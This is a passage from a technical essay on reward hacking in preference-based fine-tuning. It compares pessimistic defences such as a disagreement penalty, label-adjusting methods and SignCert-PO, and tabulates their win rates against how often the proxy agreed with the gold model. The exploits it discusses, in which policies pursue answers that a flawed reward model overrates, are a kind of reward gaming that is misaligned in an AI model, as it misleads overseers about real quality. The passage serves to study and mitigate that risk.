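These guarantees are stronger than any that a penalty on a reward model provides, but no one can run this agent. The true environment must be among the models it considers, and a set of models large enough to make that plausible is too large to compute with. The performance guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never gives the excellent answer, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find it.

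Whether to discourage novelty depends mainly on the stakes. If one failure can do irreparable harm, as in the variant where the exploit has a true reward of −1,000, avoiding it is worth missing a better answer. A bad summary of a Reddit post does much less harm, so it makes sense to accept some exploits in exchange for better answers. Even Cohen and Hutter mention that Gaskett found experimentally in 2003 that always assuming the worst possible outcome does more harm than good.

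### Measuring what pessimism refuses

Good answers can also be passed over because the data make them look bad. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes this from the usual form of reward hacking, in which poor answers look good. Both errors arise when an answer appears in few comparisons. Labelers sometimes choose the worse of two answers, and one such mistake may be the only evidence about an answer.

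For a dataset of any size, there is a problem with three possible answers in which the initial model is already the best attainable. On this problem, DPO and several related methods have about a 10% chance of making the model worse by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these methods keep the policy near the initial model, but that doesn't prevent the damage. Marking down uncertain scores would make this error worse, because it would further lower the score of an answer that the data already underrate.

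Rashidinejad and Tian treat the two errors separately. They use a pessimistic objective to guard against poor answers that look good. To protect good answers that look bad, they gradually change the labels of untrustworthy pairs until those pairs stop influencing training, which leaves the initial model's behavior largely in place. The combination beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. An engineer using it can trade one error against the other, and so also has to choose a balance between them.

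The clearest measurements of the cost of excessive pessimism come from SignCert-PO's own strength parameter. Instead of fixing ε, Ono and colleagues choose a share q, and in each batch they set ε so that a share q of the answers have a radius below it. Those are the answers whose advantages change sign. The table shows the win rates on TL;DR and how often the proxy agreed with the gold model during training:

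| q | Win rate, Pythia 1B | Proxy accuracy, Pythia 1B | Win rate, Qwen 1.5B | Proxy accuracy, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.0% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 60.6% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 64.6% | 53.6% | 71.7% |

With Pythia, whose reward model was barely better than chance during plain training, the best share was 0.4. With Qwen, every increase in q made the summaries worse, by 13 points at a share of 0.5, so the best value for one model would have been wrong for the other. Ono and colleagues chose q using the gold model's win rates on the evaluation prompts, so tuning q requires true-reward labels, as tuning λ does.

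Proxy accuracy generally rose with q for both models, even where the win rate fell. A policy can therefore keep to answers that the reward model scores reliably and still miss better ones. Tuning q for accuracy alone would give too large a value.

The comparison of methods contains similar losses. With Qwen 3B, plain Dr.GRPO won 89.9% of comparisons, while BSPO won 63.1% and the disagreement penalty 81.8%. The figures for the two pessimistic methods each come from one run, and a poor setting or implementation could explain part of the difference. But a loss is what one would expect if most of the new answers the reward model favored really were better.

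Each of these figures is the net effect of avoiding exploits and refusing good answers. An engineer can separate the two in best-of-N by finding the prompts where the pessimistic rule and the plain proxy select different answers and having people rate both. The share of prompts where the plain proxy's choice is rated higher shows how often pessimism refused a better answer, and the average rating difference on those prompts shows how much worse its choices were.
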